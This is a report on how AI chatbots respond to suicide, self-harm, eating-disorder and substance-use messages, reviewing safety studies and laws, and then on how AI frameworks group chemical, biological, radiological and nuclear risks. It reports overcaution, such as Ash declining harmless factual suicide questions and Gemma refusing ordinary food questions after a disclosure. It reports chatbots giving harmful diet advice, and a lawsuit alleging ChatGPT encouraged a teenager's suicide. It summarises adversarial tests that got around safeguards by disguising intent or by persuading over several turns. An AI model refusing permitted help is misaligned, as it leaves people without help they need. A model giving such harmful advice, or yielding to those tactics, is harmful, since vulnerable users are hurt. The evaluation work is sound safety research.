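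According to the *Authors' reply* to House, safety plans are meant to prevent suicide attempts rather than non-suicidal self-harm specifically, but such self-harm is an important risk factor for suicide. A good response to self-harm therefore includes asking about suicide and taking the answer seriously if it is no.

The size of the added risk is still hard to determine. Roncete and colleagues report that people who harm themselves are 16 times as likely as the general population to die by suicide. Their review defines self-harm without regard to intent and excludes minor injuries that don't lead to a clinic visit. The figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a teenager who has injured herself without suicidal intent and has never seen a doctor about it.

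The same review offers some direct evidence that grouping can hide a difference. It covered trials of help that began within a month of the episode, and no type of help significantly reduced repeat self-harm. About two-thirds of the trials accepted people regardless of suicidal intent. At 6 to 12 months, the estimated benefit was significantly larger in trials that required suicidal intent. Roncete and colleagues suggest that mixing people with and without suicidal intent may help explain why the average effects are so modest.

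That result deserves some caution because the difference was significant in only one of three follow-up periods, and neither group of trials showed a clear benefit on its own. The researchers also tested about eight characteristics in each period, enough tests to expect roughly one significant result by chance.

Roncete and colleagues also explain why emergency departments often treat the two together. Intent can be ambivalent or change within hours, and people may remember it differently afterwards, so a clinician who waits to be certain of it may act too late. Their case for a common approach is strongest during a crisis, when the first task is to keep someone safe, and weaker when clinicians are choosing a treatment for the following months.

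There is little evidence on treating self-injury alone. Homan and colleagues found that only one of 36 trials measured it. *Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts*, a study of adolescents after emergency care, found that parents' perception of the safety plan was associated with reductions in self-injury, but not in thoughts of self-injury or suicide. It concludes that a safety plan can contain a crisis at first but isn't a complete treatment.

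Dialectical behaviour therapy, a longer treatment, addresses the purpose of self-injury more directly by teaching people other ways to tolerate distress and manage emotion. Roncete and colleagues cite high-certainty evidence that the version for adolescents reduces repeated self-harm, but most of the trials enrolled people well after the dangerous first month.

### Eating disorders

An eating disorder can feel like an achievement. Clinicians call symptoms ego-syntonic when a person experiences them as part of who they are or want to be, which is common in anorexia. A boy who asks how to hide his skipped meals may be afraid of losing the disorder, and the help he wants would make it harder for his parents to intervene.

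An eating disorder can become physically dangerous without anything that sounds like a crisis. Restricting food or purging can disturb the heart and the balance of salts in the blood while the person still looks well. Weight is also an unreliable guide. In its guideline *Eating disorders* (2017), Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians not to decide whether to offer treatment on a single measure such as body mass index. Sharon Maxwell, an advocate, told Winecoff and Klyman in an interview that encouragement to lose weight had allowed her to go undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years, until she almost died.

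Maxwell was one of the 15 experts interviewed for the taxonomy of seven risks. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how patients use AI and which exchanges might be risky. The experts later checked a draft of the results.

A safety team would probably recognise three of the seven eating disorder risks without help: encouraging disordered behaviour, helping to conceal symptoms, and creating "thinspiration" (images or text that make extreme thinness seem attractive). The other four can occur in a polite conversation that breaks no obvious rule. A chatbot can give generalised diet and health advice, reinforce a user's harsh self-criticism, draw too much attention to the body, or repeat stereotypes about who gets eating disorders.

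Diet advice is the hardest of these to handle because it can be correct and still do harm. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist, told the interviewers that an answer may follow guidelines for the general population and still be "just wrong for this population". Brittany Matheson, a clinical researcher at Stanford, said a doughnut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Another psychologist said people with anorexia may turn information about a normal diet into a rigid rule. A warning at the end of the answer may not help, since people with eating disorders often process such information in a biased way.

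The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, ran a chatbot called Tessa for people with eating disorders. Tessa was designed to give only prewritten answers, but Winecoff and Klyman recount that its technology supplier switched it to a generative model without the charity's knowledge. It began giving weight-loss advice, and the charity shut it down in 2023 after a public outcry.

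Refusing every question about diet would be a bad solution. Most people who ask about losing weight don't have an eating disorder, and the experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. On social media, strict moderation has removed posts about recovery, which left some users feeling isolated and erased. Clinicians often take a middle course. When a patient demands to know why they need so much food, Savannah Erwin, another of the psychologists, might respond to the uncertainty behind the question and ask what nourishing themselves means to them. A chatbot could do something similar, though it can't see the person's face or know their history unless they share it.

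Winecoff and Klyman's interviews identified possible dangers but not how often they occur. They chose not to interview people about their own experience of eating disorders, partly because discussing the material might upset those people. They also didn't measure how current systems behave, and couldn't say much about how the risks differ between anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder. The category "eating disorders" itself groups several conditions, and advice that helps with one may not suit another.

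### Substance use

Substance use covers even more varied situations. A student who takes a pill may never take another. Someone else may drink heavily every day, depend on a prescribed sedative, or use opioids with nobody else present. Some of these people want to stop and some don't, but nearly all have a reason to want accurate safety information.

Naloxone, a medicine that can reverse an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time, is a clear example of harm reduction. *Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution in Massachusetts* (Walley, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) followed 19 communities as programmes taught people to recognise an overdose and gave them naloxone. Compared with places and years without a programme, death rates from opioid overdose were 27 per cent lower where programmes had enrolled a modest number of people and 46 per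 cent lower where they had enrolled more. The study wasn't randomised, so other local differences may account for part of the gap.

The main argument against harm reduction is that making drug use safer may lead to more of it. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, found that American laws widening access to naloxone led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no reduction in deaths. They studied laws, which may or may not get naloxone to people in a position to use it, whereas Walley and colleagues studied programmes that trained people and gave them naloxone. The conflict matters for naloxone policy but has less bearing on the student, who has already decided to take the pill and wants to know about alcohol.

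Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who want to change, or half want to. The counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. *Motivational interviewing for substance use reduction* (Schwenker, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 trials with 22,776 participants. Compared with no treatment, motivational interviewing reduced substance use by about half a standard deviation immediately afterwards, but by only about a fifth of one at the first follow-up, and the effect kept shrinking after that. The benefit is modest, but the treatment doesn't require people to agree at the outset that they have a problem.

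Encouraging someone to stop using a substance can itself be dangerous. A person whose body has adapted to heavy daily drinking may have seizures or a life-threatening state of confusion if they stop abruptly. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration strengthened its warnings on benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes many anti-anxiety drugs, because stopping suddenly or cutting down too fast can also cause life-threatening seizures. If a man tells a chatbot that he has drunk heavily every day for years and is giving up tonight, it should tell him to get medical advice before stopping, instead of warmly congratulating him. It should also tell him that shaking, confusion, hallucinations or a seizure call for urgent care.

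Opioids carry a different risk. Withdrawal is rarely fatal, but people lose tolerance after they stop, and returning to their old dose can kill them. Doctors prescribe methadone, a longer-acting opioid, as a substitute. In *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment*, Sordo, Barrio and colleagues (2017) found 11.3 deaths a year per 1,000 people during methadone treatment and 36.1 after people left it. People who leave treatment differ from those who stay, so leaving may not cause the whole difference. Still, a chatbot could do serious harm if it treats methadone as just another drug to quit.

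### Giving everyone the response for suicide

To respond well to the suicidal woman, the chatbot would ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself and whether she might act soon. It would help her put distance between herself and any means she has considered, and would give no information about methods. It might work with her on a short plan for the next few hours, including whom she could call. It would connect her with a crisis line, or with emergency services if she may be about to act.

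Parts of the response to suicide risk also suit a person who injures herself to relieve distress. It is worth asking her about suicide, because she may have suicidal thoughts that she hasn't mentioned. But if she says she doesn't want to die and the chatbot carries on as though she did, it is ignoring what she said. Urging her to call emergency services over a minor injury could teach her to keep quiet next time. Removing whatever she uses to hurt herself may delay further injury, but she still needs another way to cope with her distress. She may also need advice on caring for a wound, which a strict rule against discussing self-harm could block.

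A boy who skips meals could truthfully say he isn't suicidal, and the response might end there, before anyone asks whether he has fainted or had chest pains, or tells him that he needs a physical check even if he feels fine. If he experiences hunger as success, he also won't see it as a crisis, so he won't start a plan that depends on him noticing one.

Even the coping exercises could do harm. Matheson warned developers of a digital tool that relaxation exercises shouldn't direct attention to the stomach, thighs or legs, because this could set off harmful preoccupations. Physical exercise, a sensible distraction for many suicidal people, may be one of the boy's symptoms. Limiting access to means makes no sense when the danger is not eating. And the adults on his contact list are probably the parents he wants to deceive, so the chatbot should encourage him to tell them or another trusted adult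 about the problem, and refuse to help him hide it.

A rule against discussing dangerous substances would keep the chatbot from telling the student that mixing the pill with alcohol can be dangerous, that the pill may not contain what the seller claims, which symptoms require an ambulance, and that being alone makes any emergency worse. The chatbot can say that not taking the pill is the safest choice and still give the student this information. Some crisis lines, including America's 988, also take calls about drugs and alcohol, but a poison centre is better placed to answer a question about a combination. For the man who drinks every day, creating "distance from means" by emptying every bottle in the house tonight might bring on dangerous withdrawal.

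An open, detailed answer about the dangers of combining drugs could also give the suicidal woman information about a method. A chatbot can reduce this risk by warning against a combination and describing the signs of an emergency without stating what amount would kill, but the warning still identifies something dangerous. If the student's message also hinted at despair, the chatbot should ask about suicide before going into detail, and still tell the student when to call an ambulance.

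## What do tests of chatbots show across these conditions?

Most researchers who have compared these conditions found that chatbots protect people better against suicide and self-harm than against eating disorders or dangerous drug use, but one large study found its worst results for suicide and self-harm. The size of the gap depends a lot on which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

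### Which conditions chatbots handle worst

Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, tested chatbots on 16 conditions from the DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. They used four kinds of adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depressive disorder, failure rates ran as high as 100 per cent, though they were typically lower.

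The newest versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81 per cent of the time on sensitive mental health questions, according to *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, an account from Northeastern University, the researchers' own institution. If that rate covers all 16 conditions equally, and none of the failures concerned suicide or self-harm, the rate for the other 14 was about 93 per cent. Anthropic's Claude did best overall, and Elon Musk's Grok matched Claude's Sonnet model.

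The study tested six proprietary models according to its abstract, but eight chatbots according to the university. The abstract's count may exclude DeepSeek because it publishes its models' weights, but that would explain a difference of only one.

Adversarial tests measure what a determined person can get a chatbot to produce, which may be very different from what an ordinary user sees. The researchers sometimes stated a harmful intention openly and sometimes disguised it, for example by posing as a novelist. The safeguards were more likely to fail when the intention was disguised. A failure rate doesn't include what a real novelist would lose if the chatbot refused.

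In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The researchers gave every model 30 prompts, ten for each condition, and repeated each prompt 100 times. The prompts came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage judged harmful.

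| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 58 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 54 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 | 35.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2 | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7 | 38.1 | 24.5 |
| Ash | 0.4 | 8.4 | 9.9 |

Every model did worse on eating disorders than on suicide and self-harm, and all except DeepSeek V3 also did worse on substance use. When the researchers followed up with a harmless-sounding reason for the request, most of the rates of harmful answers rose. On eating disorders, the general models then gave harmful answers 34 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for Ash.

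An earlier version of the paper compared Ash only with three GPT models, all from OpenAI. The later version added models from DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot, so the weakness on eating disorders is hard to attribute to one company's mistake. An average can also mislead someone choosing a model, because DeepSeek V3 has a lower overall rate than GPT-5 (17 per cent against 20) but nearly twice the rate on eating disorders.

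Each column is based on only ten prompts, and repeating a prompt 100 times measures how consistently a model responds to it, not how well the model handles different prompts. If the campaign group happened to write harder prompts about eating disorders, that would explain some of the gap. The researchers also accessed the general models through the developers' programming interface, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have.

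Even so, the suicide column doesn't fit well with the finding that safeguards for suicide and self-harm are reliable. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to suicide prompts more than a quarter of the time, so safeguards for suicide can be better than those for eating disorders and still be poor.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, found that inappropriate and harmful answers were a particular problem for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. They selected 2,046 messages from more than 239,000 in 12 public datasets and collected three answers to each from five models. After checking a language model's scores against experts' ratings, they used it to score the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) under a protocol that psychologists helped design. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast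 did so much more often.

The study's taxonomy has six categories: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, substance misuse and withdrawal, and risky behaviour. None covers eating disorders, so the results can't contradict the finding that chatbots handle those worse. Eating disorders were probably left out because the researchers defined a crisis as acute and time-sensitive. An eating disorder can take months to become dangerous, so a labeller might well mark the boy who skips meals as "no crisis".

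The results on substance use do conflict with those of the other studies, but the tests measured different skills. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used many messages from people describing their distress, whom a chatbot can fail with a bland or formulaic reply. Stamatis and colleagues tested whether a model would produce harmful content, and a model that refused every request for dangerous information could still respond badly to despair.

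The six-part taxonomy separates suicidal thoughts from non-suicidal self-injury so that systems can respond more specifically to each. But the researchers gave every message a single label, which suits a message with one clear subject better than one from someone who drinks heavily and also wants to die.

### When a good score means little

Stamatis and colleagues also ran the part of SimpleSafetyTests that pools suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Each GPT model answered safely all 2,000 times, and Ash gave one unsafe answer. Yet the same GPT models gave harmful answers to between 18 and 58 per cent of the campaign group's prompts about eating disorders.

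Pooling doesn't explain this contrast, because a perfect score has no failures for an average to hide. The same models also gave harmful answers to between 12 and 44 per cent of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, so the contrast isn't limited to eating disorders. The prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are requests for plainly dangerous things, which these models recognise. A developer who relied on the test would be badly misled about eating disorders, but splitting the results into three wouldn't have helped, because the test needed harder questions.

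Another near-perfect result looks worse when counted by conversation instead of by answer. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a test by Schoene and Canca in which a user tries over several messages to talk a model out of its safeguards. In the suicide version, 98.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers were safe. But each of the 100 conversations contained 11 answers, and 12 answers were unsafe. If each unsafe answer came in a different conversation, the user succeeded in 12 per cent of conversations.

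A chatbot can also have a low rate of harmful content because it answers very little. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to each model and recorded how often it answered directly. Clinicians in a study by McBain and colleagues (2025) had already rated the questions for risk, and they rated four as very low risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. The GPT models answered those four directly every time, and Ash did so about 5 per cent of the time. The other three general models, which appear only in the paper's later version, did so 36 per cent (DeepSeek V3), 53 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 63 per cent (Kimi K2) of the time.

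Ash, a chatbot built for emotional support, answered directly only 25 per cent of the time when asked where to find good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Every other model did so at least 74 per cent of the time. When a user reported having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Ash did best, at 93 per cent. A product built for emotional support may have good reasons not to serve as a reference source.

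Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash adjusts its directness to the level of risk more appropriately than the general models do, but their figures only partly support this. As risk rose from very low to very high, GPT-5's rate of direct answers fell steadily, from 100 per cent to 89, 62, 34 and 0. Ash's rates were 5, 27, 18, 0 and 0.2 per cent. Ash was clearly safer on the high-risk questions, a third of which GPT-5 answered directly, but it seems to avoid answering most factual questions about suicide, even harmless ones.

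The abstract of the earlier version blurs the distinction further. It gives rates of "enabling or harmful content" about suicide and self-injury as 0.4 to 11.27 per cent for Ash and 29.0 to 54.4 per cent for general models. The higher number in each range is the rate of direct answers to all 30 questions, so it includes answers that give the national suicide rate.

Ash's makers also have evidence from real use, which most studies of chatbots lack. They sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-injury, and psychologists read the flagged conversations that Ash's own detector had missed. They found no suicidal users who hadn't received crisis resources, but they found three users who had apparently mentioned self-injury and hadn't received them. More users may have gone without these resources, because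 nobody read the conversations that the language model didn't flag.

In one of those three conversations, a user felt an urge to self-injure, and Ash talked with them until it faded. The user left a grateful comment. Under a measure shared by suicide and self-injury, the conversation counted as a miss because Ash hadn't given a helpline number. That standard makes sense for someone who may be about to attempt suicide, but for someone who self-injures to relieve a feeling, helping the feeling pass may be the better response.

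The audit covered only suicide and self-injury, so it offers no evidence about how Ash treats people with eating disorders or drug problems outside a test.

### Recognising an eating disorder

A chatbot can't adapt its advice to an eating disorder unless something in the conversation reveals one. To find out which signs make a difference, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, built 11,712 prompts by joining a statement about the user to a request. The statement could be neutral, such as a wish to eat well, or risky, such as a disclosure of anorexia or a false claim of a specialist's approval. The request could also be neutral, such as asking what to eat today, or risky, such as asking for a meal plan with far too few calories.

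They tested three small models from 2024 whose weights are public, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A program looked for telltale words to count how often each model refused completely. The results, in per cent, were:

| Statement and request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral statement, risky request | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Risky statement, neutral request | 94 | 46 | 46 |
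| Both risky | 83 | 97 | 70 |

Gemma's refusals depended almost entirely on what users revealed about themselves. It refused 94 per cent of ordinary requests that followed a risky statement, but only 2 per cent of dangerous requests made without one. For example, it would usually refuse an ordinary question about food from someone who had mentioned anorexia and provide a starvation plan to someone who asked for one without saying why.

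A clinician who specialises in eating disorders and co-wrote the paper then rated 268 of the answers and judged 45 per cent safe. When a neutral statement preceded a risky request, 15 of each model's 21 answers were unsafe. When both parts were neutral, about 30 per cent of Gemma's and Llama's advice was still unsafe, compared with one answer in 23 from Qwen. These samples are small, and the ratings reflect one specialist's judgement about people who might be vulnerable. Other people could use some of the same advice without harm.

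The clinician rated every complete refusal as safe. "Safe" here means that the chatbot gave no bad advice, so a developer can't tell from the rating whether the user got any help. Pucci and colleagues add that the clinicians they consulted wanted a balance between safety and empathy.

The refusal rates for Qwen may also be unreliable. The clinician's sample includes 45 Qwen answers to prompts with a risky statement. At the rates in the table, about 26 of those should have been complete refusals, but none were. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the program counted some answers as refusals that a human reader wouldn't.

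Models also gave weaker protection to users who named a less widely recognised eating disorder. A single score for eating disorders would hide this difference. A false claim of professional authority made Qwen much more willing to comply, although Gemma continued to refuse.

Wang and colleagues used 97 questions from the eating-disorder forum, none of them written to test a chatbot, so the signs of illness were unintentional, such as a community's slang or a fear of gaining weight. They put each question to three newer models, Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, first on its own and then with each of 16 short invented profiles of the user. Claude rated every answer on the seven risks in Winecoff and Klyman's taxonomy. A score of 100 per cent meant low risk on all seven.

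High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a profile. When a profile openly mentioned an eating disorder, scores rose by 10 to 14 points. The models could evidently answer the same questions more safely, but they often failed to unless the user explicitly stated the problem.

Body size mattered even more. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher when the profile gave a low body mass index than when it gave a high one, and Qwen scored 25 points higher. Answers were also safer for women than for men and for White users than for Black or Asian users, usually by less than five points. People made the same error with Sharon Maxwell, whose eating disorder went undiagnosed for a long time.

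When users disclosed an eating disorder, scores improved for some risks but fell for one of the seven, which covers stereotypes about who gets eating disorders. The models gave more careful advice but often didn't correct users' misconceptions.

The models refused only 0.04 per cent of the time. They did best at not helping people conceal symptoms, and worst at giving general diet advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour. A boy who asks how to hide his skipped meals may therefore get a safer answer than if he asked for a strict diet.

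Wang and colleagues' results probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. They tested only one answer to each question, and safeguards may weaken over a long conversation. A clinical expert who checked a sample agreed with 74 per cent of Claude's ratings, and in most of the other cases Claude had rated the risk lower than the expert did. Many of the profiles also included the user's current and target body mass index, which gave the models more information than an eating-disorder disclosure alone.

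### What the laws tell companies to prevent

A California law gives companies another reason to deal with suicide first. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The chatbot must refer users who express any of these to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. From July 2027, operators must also give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of these referrals.

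New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, is similar. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and self-harm and referring users to crisis services. The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without intent to die. That clearly includes cutting, but it doesn't obviously include skipping meals to get thinner. Neither law names eating disorders or substance use.

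In its list of the content most harmful to children, Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has separate entries for material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, for deliberate self-injury, and for eating disorders and behaviours associated with them. For all three, services where users share content must use proportionate systems to prevent children of any age from encountering the material. Content that encourages people to take harmful substances is on another list, for which services have a weaker duty to protect children in the age groups they judge to be at risk.

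A separate entry in a law therefore doesn't create a separate response, but it does require a company checking its compliance to look for eating-disorder content by name. Neither American law requires this. A common duty is also easier to defend for posts than for a chatbot's conversations, because keeping a child from seeing a post that promotes starvation is much like keeping a child from seeing one that promotes suicide, and nobody has to decide what to say to the child.

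The American laws, by contrast, prescribe part of the chatbot's reply. If California only added "eating disorders" to its list, operators would have to detect them but could still comply by sending the boy to a suicide hotline. A useful amendment would also have to specify a different referral, such as one to a doctor who can check his physical health.

Britain's list also doesn't cover the failures that Wang and colleagues found most often, because ordinary diet advice doesn't explicitly promote an eating disorder, even if it harms someone who has one. The duty Parliament passed in 2023 applied to services where users share content, with a parallel duty for search engines, so its effect on a private chatbot conversation depends on how the service works.

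### Why eating disorders might fare worse

Grouping these risks in one category could cause the gap. If most of the messages in a self-harm category concern suicide, a detector trained on it may learn the signs of suicide and little else. But the models in Wang and colleagues' study don't seem to have mistaken eating disorders for suicide, because they nearly always gave advice instead of offering helplines and refusing requests.

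The comparison between conditions weakly supports the pooling explanation. Taxonomies usually group eating disorders with suicide and put drug use elsewhere. But in Stamatis and colleagues' results, five of the six general models did worse on eating disorders than on substance use. Sharing a category with suicide evidently didn't give eating disorders the same protection. A detector that performs poorly on the smaller members of its category would produce this result, but so would harder prompts about eating disorders.

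Public attention may also help explain why chatbots handle suicide better than other conditions. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods. OpenAI denied responsibility. According to Northeastern University, the company has since added safeguards for suicide and self-harm, and Schoene and Canca, who had earlier found such safeguards severely lacking across chatbots, now find that they hold up in most models. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as teenagers might use them. It also found that responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly, because companies had concentrated on detecting them, but that the chatbots remained unsafe for the wider range of conditions that young people have.

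The order of OpenAI's releases complicates that account. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few weeks before the Raines sued, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards. In Stamatis and colleagues' test, harmful answers about suicide and self-harm rose from 12 per cent with GPT-5 to 44 per cent with GPT-5.1, then fell to 29 per cent with GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have put its new protections into the ChatGPT app, which the researchers didn't test. Canca told her university that some models were more guarded about gambling and insomnia than about eating disorders, and lawsuits over suicide don't explain that either.

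Chatbots' difficulty with implicit cues has the best experimental support, because Wang and colleagues changed what the user disclosed while keeping the question the same. Chatbots have this weakness with other conditions too. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models they tested handled indirect signs of a crisis poorly. Eating disorders may simply produce more indirect messages, because people whose symptoms are ego-syntonic have little reason to describe them as a problem, while someone in despair may say so outright.

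Missed hints can't explain every failure. When prompts combined a risky statement with an ordinary request, the clinician in Pucci and colleagues' study judged 21 of Qwen's 23 answers unsafe, even though many of those prompts named the disorder.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the studies can't show how much each one contributes. Wang and colleagues and Pucci and colleagues tested only eating disorders. They found that disclosure changes the answer, but without a matching set of messages about suicide, they couldn't measure how much of the gap comes from missing disclosures. Schoene and colleagues and Stamatis and colleagues compared conditions, but a fair comparison would need prompts that are equally explicit and difficult across conditions. None of the four studies examined how developers had labelled the training data, so none could observe pooling directly.

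A developer could test pooling by training two copies of a detector on the same messages, one with a single self-harm label and the other with separate labels for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. The developer would then try both on new messages, with the same mix of open and indirect statements for each condition. If separate labels helped only with open statements, people like the boy would gain little from them, and the developer might do more good by teaching the chatbot to ask a question before it gives diet advice.

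## Do chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks belong together?

When suicide and eating disorders share a category, the better-known risk may get most of the attention. Arms-control specialists raised a similar problem long before chatbots existed, arguing that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) made very different weapons seem equally dangerous and led governments to plan badly for all of them. AI developers have adopted a closely related category, CBRN, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

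### From "mass destruction" to CBRN

The grouping is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", as Enemark recounts in *Farewell to WMD* (2011). Three years later a United Nations commission defined such weapons to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon with comparable effects. The commission was responsible for conventional arms and wanted to specify which weapons it would not handle, so the grouping began partly as a list of exclusions from its work.

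Until around the 1991 Gulf War, people who spoke of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) almost always meant nuclear weapons. Later the phrase became more common and harder to define. In a 2006 survey summarised by Enemark, Seth Carus of the US National Defense University found more than 40 definitions, most of which fell into five groups. The most common covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Adding radiological weapons gives CBRN, and adding high explosives gives CBRNE. A broader group includes other means of mass disruption, such as cyberattacks, and another covers anything that kills or destroys on a massive scale, whatever the type of weapon. American criminal law defines WMD so broadly that prosecutors have brought WMD charges over pipe bombs.

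"CBRN" is less vague than "WMD" because it names the risks it covers. But Franklin, in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, warns that American agencies treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE essentially as synonyms, which may hamper their coordination in preventing and responding to attacks.

AI developers and regulators adopted the CBRN grouping almost unchanged. OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities (2023) tracked CBRN threats as a single category. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards against requests that make it easier to develop CBRN or cyber weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists CBRN as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

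### What the arms-control critics objected to

Panofsky (1998), a physicist who had directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, argued in *Dismantling the Concept of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differ in how many people they can kill, whether anyone can defend against them, what an attacker could use them for, and how the law treats them. He illustrated the difference in defences with the Second World War. British air defences shot down about one in ten attacking aircraft, which reduced a German unit to about a third of its strength after ten sorties, and London survived. A single large thermonuclear warhead would have destroyed most of the city if it had got through. By contrast, gas masks and protective clothing can be quite effective against chemical and biological weapons.

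Panofsky thought chemical weapons didn't belong in the same group as biological and nuclear weapons, and suggested "weapons of terror" as a better name for them. But his main worry was that whenever a chemical or biological crisis caught public attention, the shared label made it easier to forget that nuclear weapons were the greater danger. Threatening nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks also raised the status of those weapons, since it implied that they were a poor country's equivalent of the bomb.

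Enemark's main example of the damage is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American officials made their case in terms of WMD, which grouped chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Iraq was highly likely to have chemical weapons, but much of the fear came from nuclear weapons, which there was no evidence it had. After the invasion, the Central Intelligence Agency used a stricter definition in its report on Iraq's weapons, under which a single chemical or biological artillery shell was too small to count. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, dropped the phrase from its reference book on these weapons. In *The End of "WMD"* (2005), Cirincione explained that it "confuses officials, befuddles the public" and justifies policies that more precise language wouldn't support.

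The label also encouraged governments to reuse a response that suited only one kind of weapon. In 2003 a group of states launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments of WMD and related materials. Interception makes sense for nuclear material, which is rare and traceable. Enemark objects that it does little about biological weapons, because most of the organisms occur in nature and in many laboratories, and the ability to misuse them spreads mainly through scientists' knowledge.

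Michelle Bentley argues in *Weapons of Mass Destruction and US Foreign Policy* that these critics overlook how people construct political language, and so misdescribe what the concept means. Enemark (2012), in *The Unfinished Business of Abandoning WMD*, replied that the conflation was still dangerous and open to political manipulation. Bentley's point is reasonable for speeches and treaties, where a phrase can express shared condemnation without claiming that the weapons it covers are alike. It is a weaker defence of a category in a safety test, because people use the test's result to decide what a model can do.

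Carus doubted that anyone could still abandon the term "WMD", because it appears in arms-control treaties and has become part of American politics. Enemark proposed replacing it in those treaties with "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". AI developers more or less do this by writing "CBRN". Listing the members fixes the vagueness, but the older objection to grouping them still applies if a developer gives the whole list one score or one threshold.

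### How the four compare

The table compares the four at a general level.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Usually local | From a few cases to a pandemic | Usually few direct deaths, but lasting contamination | One weapon can destroy a city |
| Spreads by itself? | No | Some agents do | No, though contamination can travel | No, though fallout can travel |
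| Main bottleneck | Materials and skill | Mostly knowledge and skill | Mostly access to radioactive material | Materials, industrial capacity and secret knowledge |
| Main treaty | A ban, with inspections | A ban, without inspections | None of its own | Limits on spread, with inspections |
| Legitimate work that uses the same knowledge | Very large: industry, farming, medicine | Very large: medicine, public health, research | Moderate: hospitals, industry | Smaller: energy, research |
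| Where a model's information could matter most | Explaining technical work to novices, and planning | Giving novices the advice of an experienced scientist | Turning scattered public facts into a coherent plan | Helping states or smugglers more than lone individuals |

Past attacks with these weapons have differed greatly in how many people they killed. According to Enemark, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed 68,000 people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. Conventional firebombing killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in 1945, so death toll doesn't explain why the group includes chemical weapons but not conventional ones.

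Biological weapons are the hardest of the four to classify. A 1993 assessment for the US Congress estimated that an anthrax attack on a large city, in the most severe scenario it considered, would kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Enemark points out that the assessment called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary", and that people who quote the figures usually omit this caveat. Even the biological category combines harms with very different limits, because smallpox passes from person to person and anthrax doesn't. In 2011, Enemark judged mass casualties to be the least likely outcome of a biological attack, but that judgement rested partly on practical difficulties that better tools might reduce.

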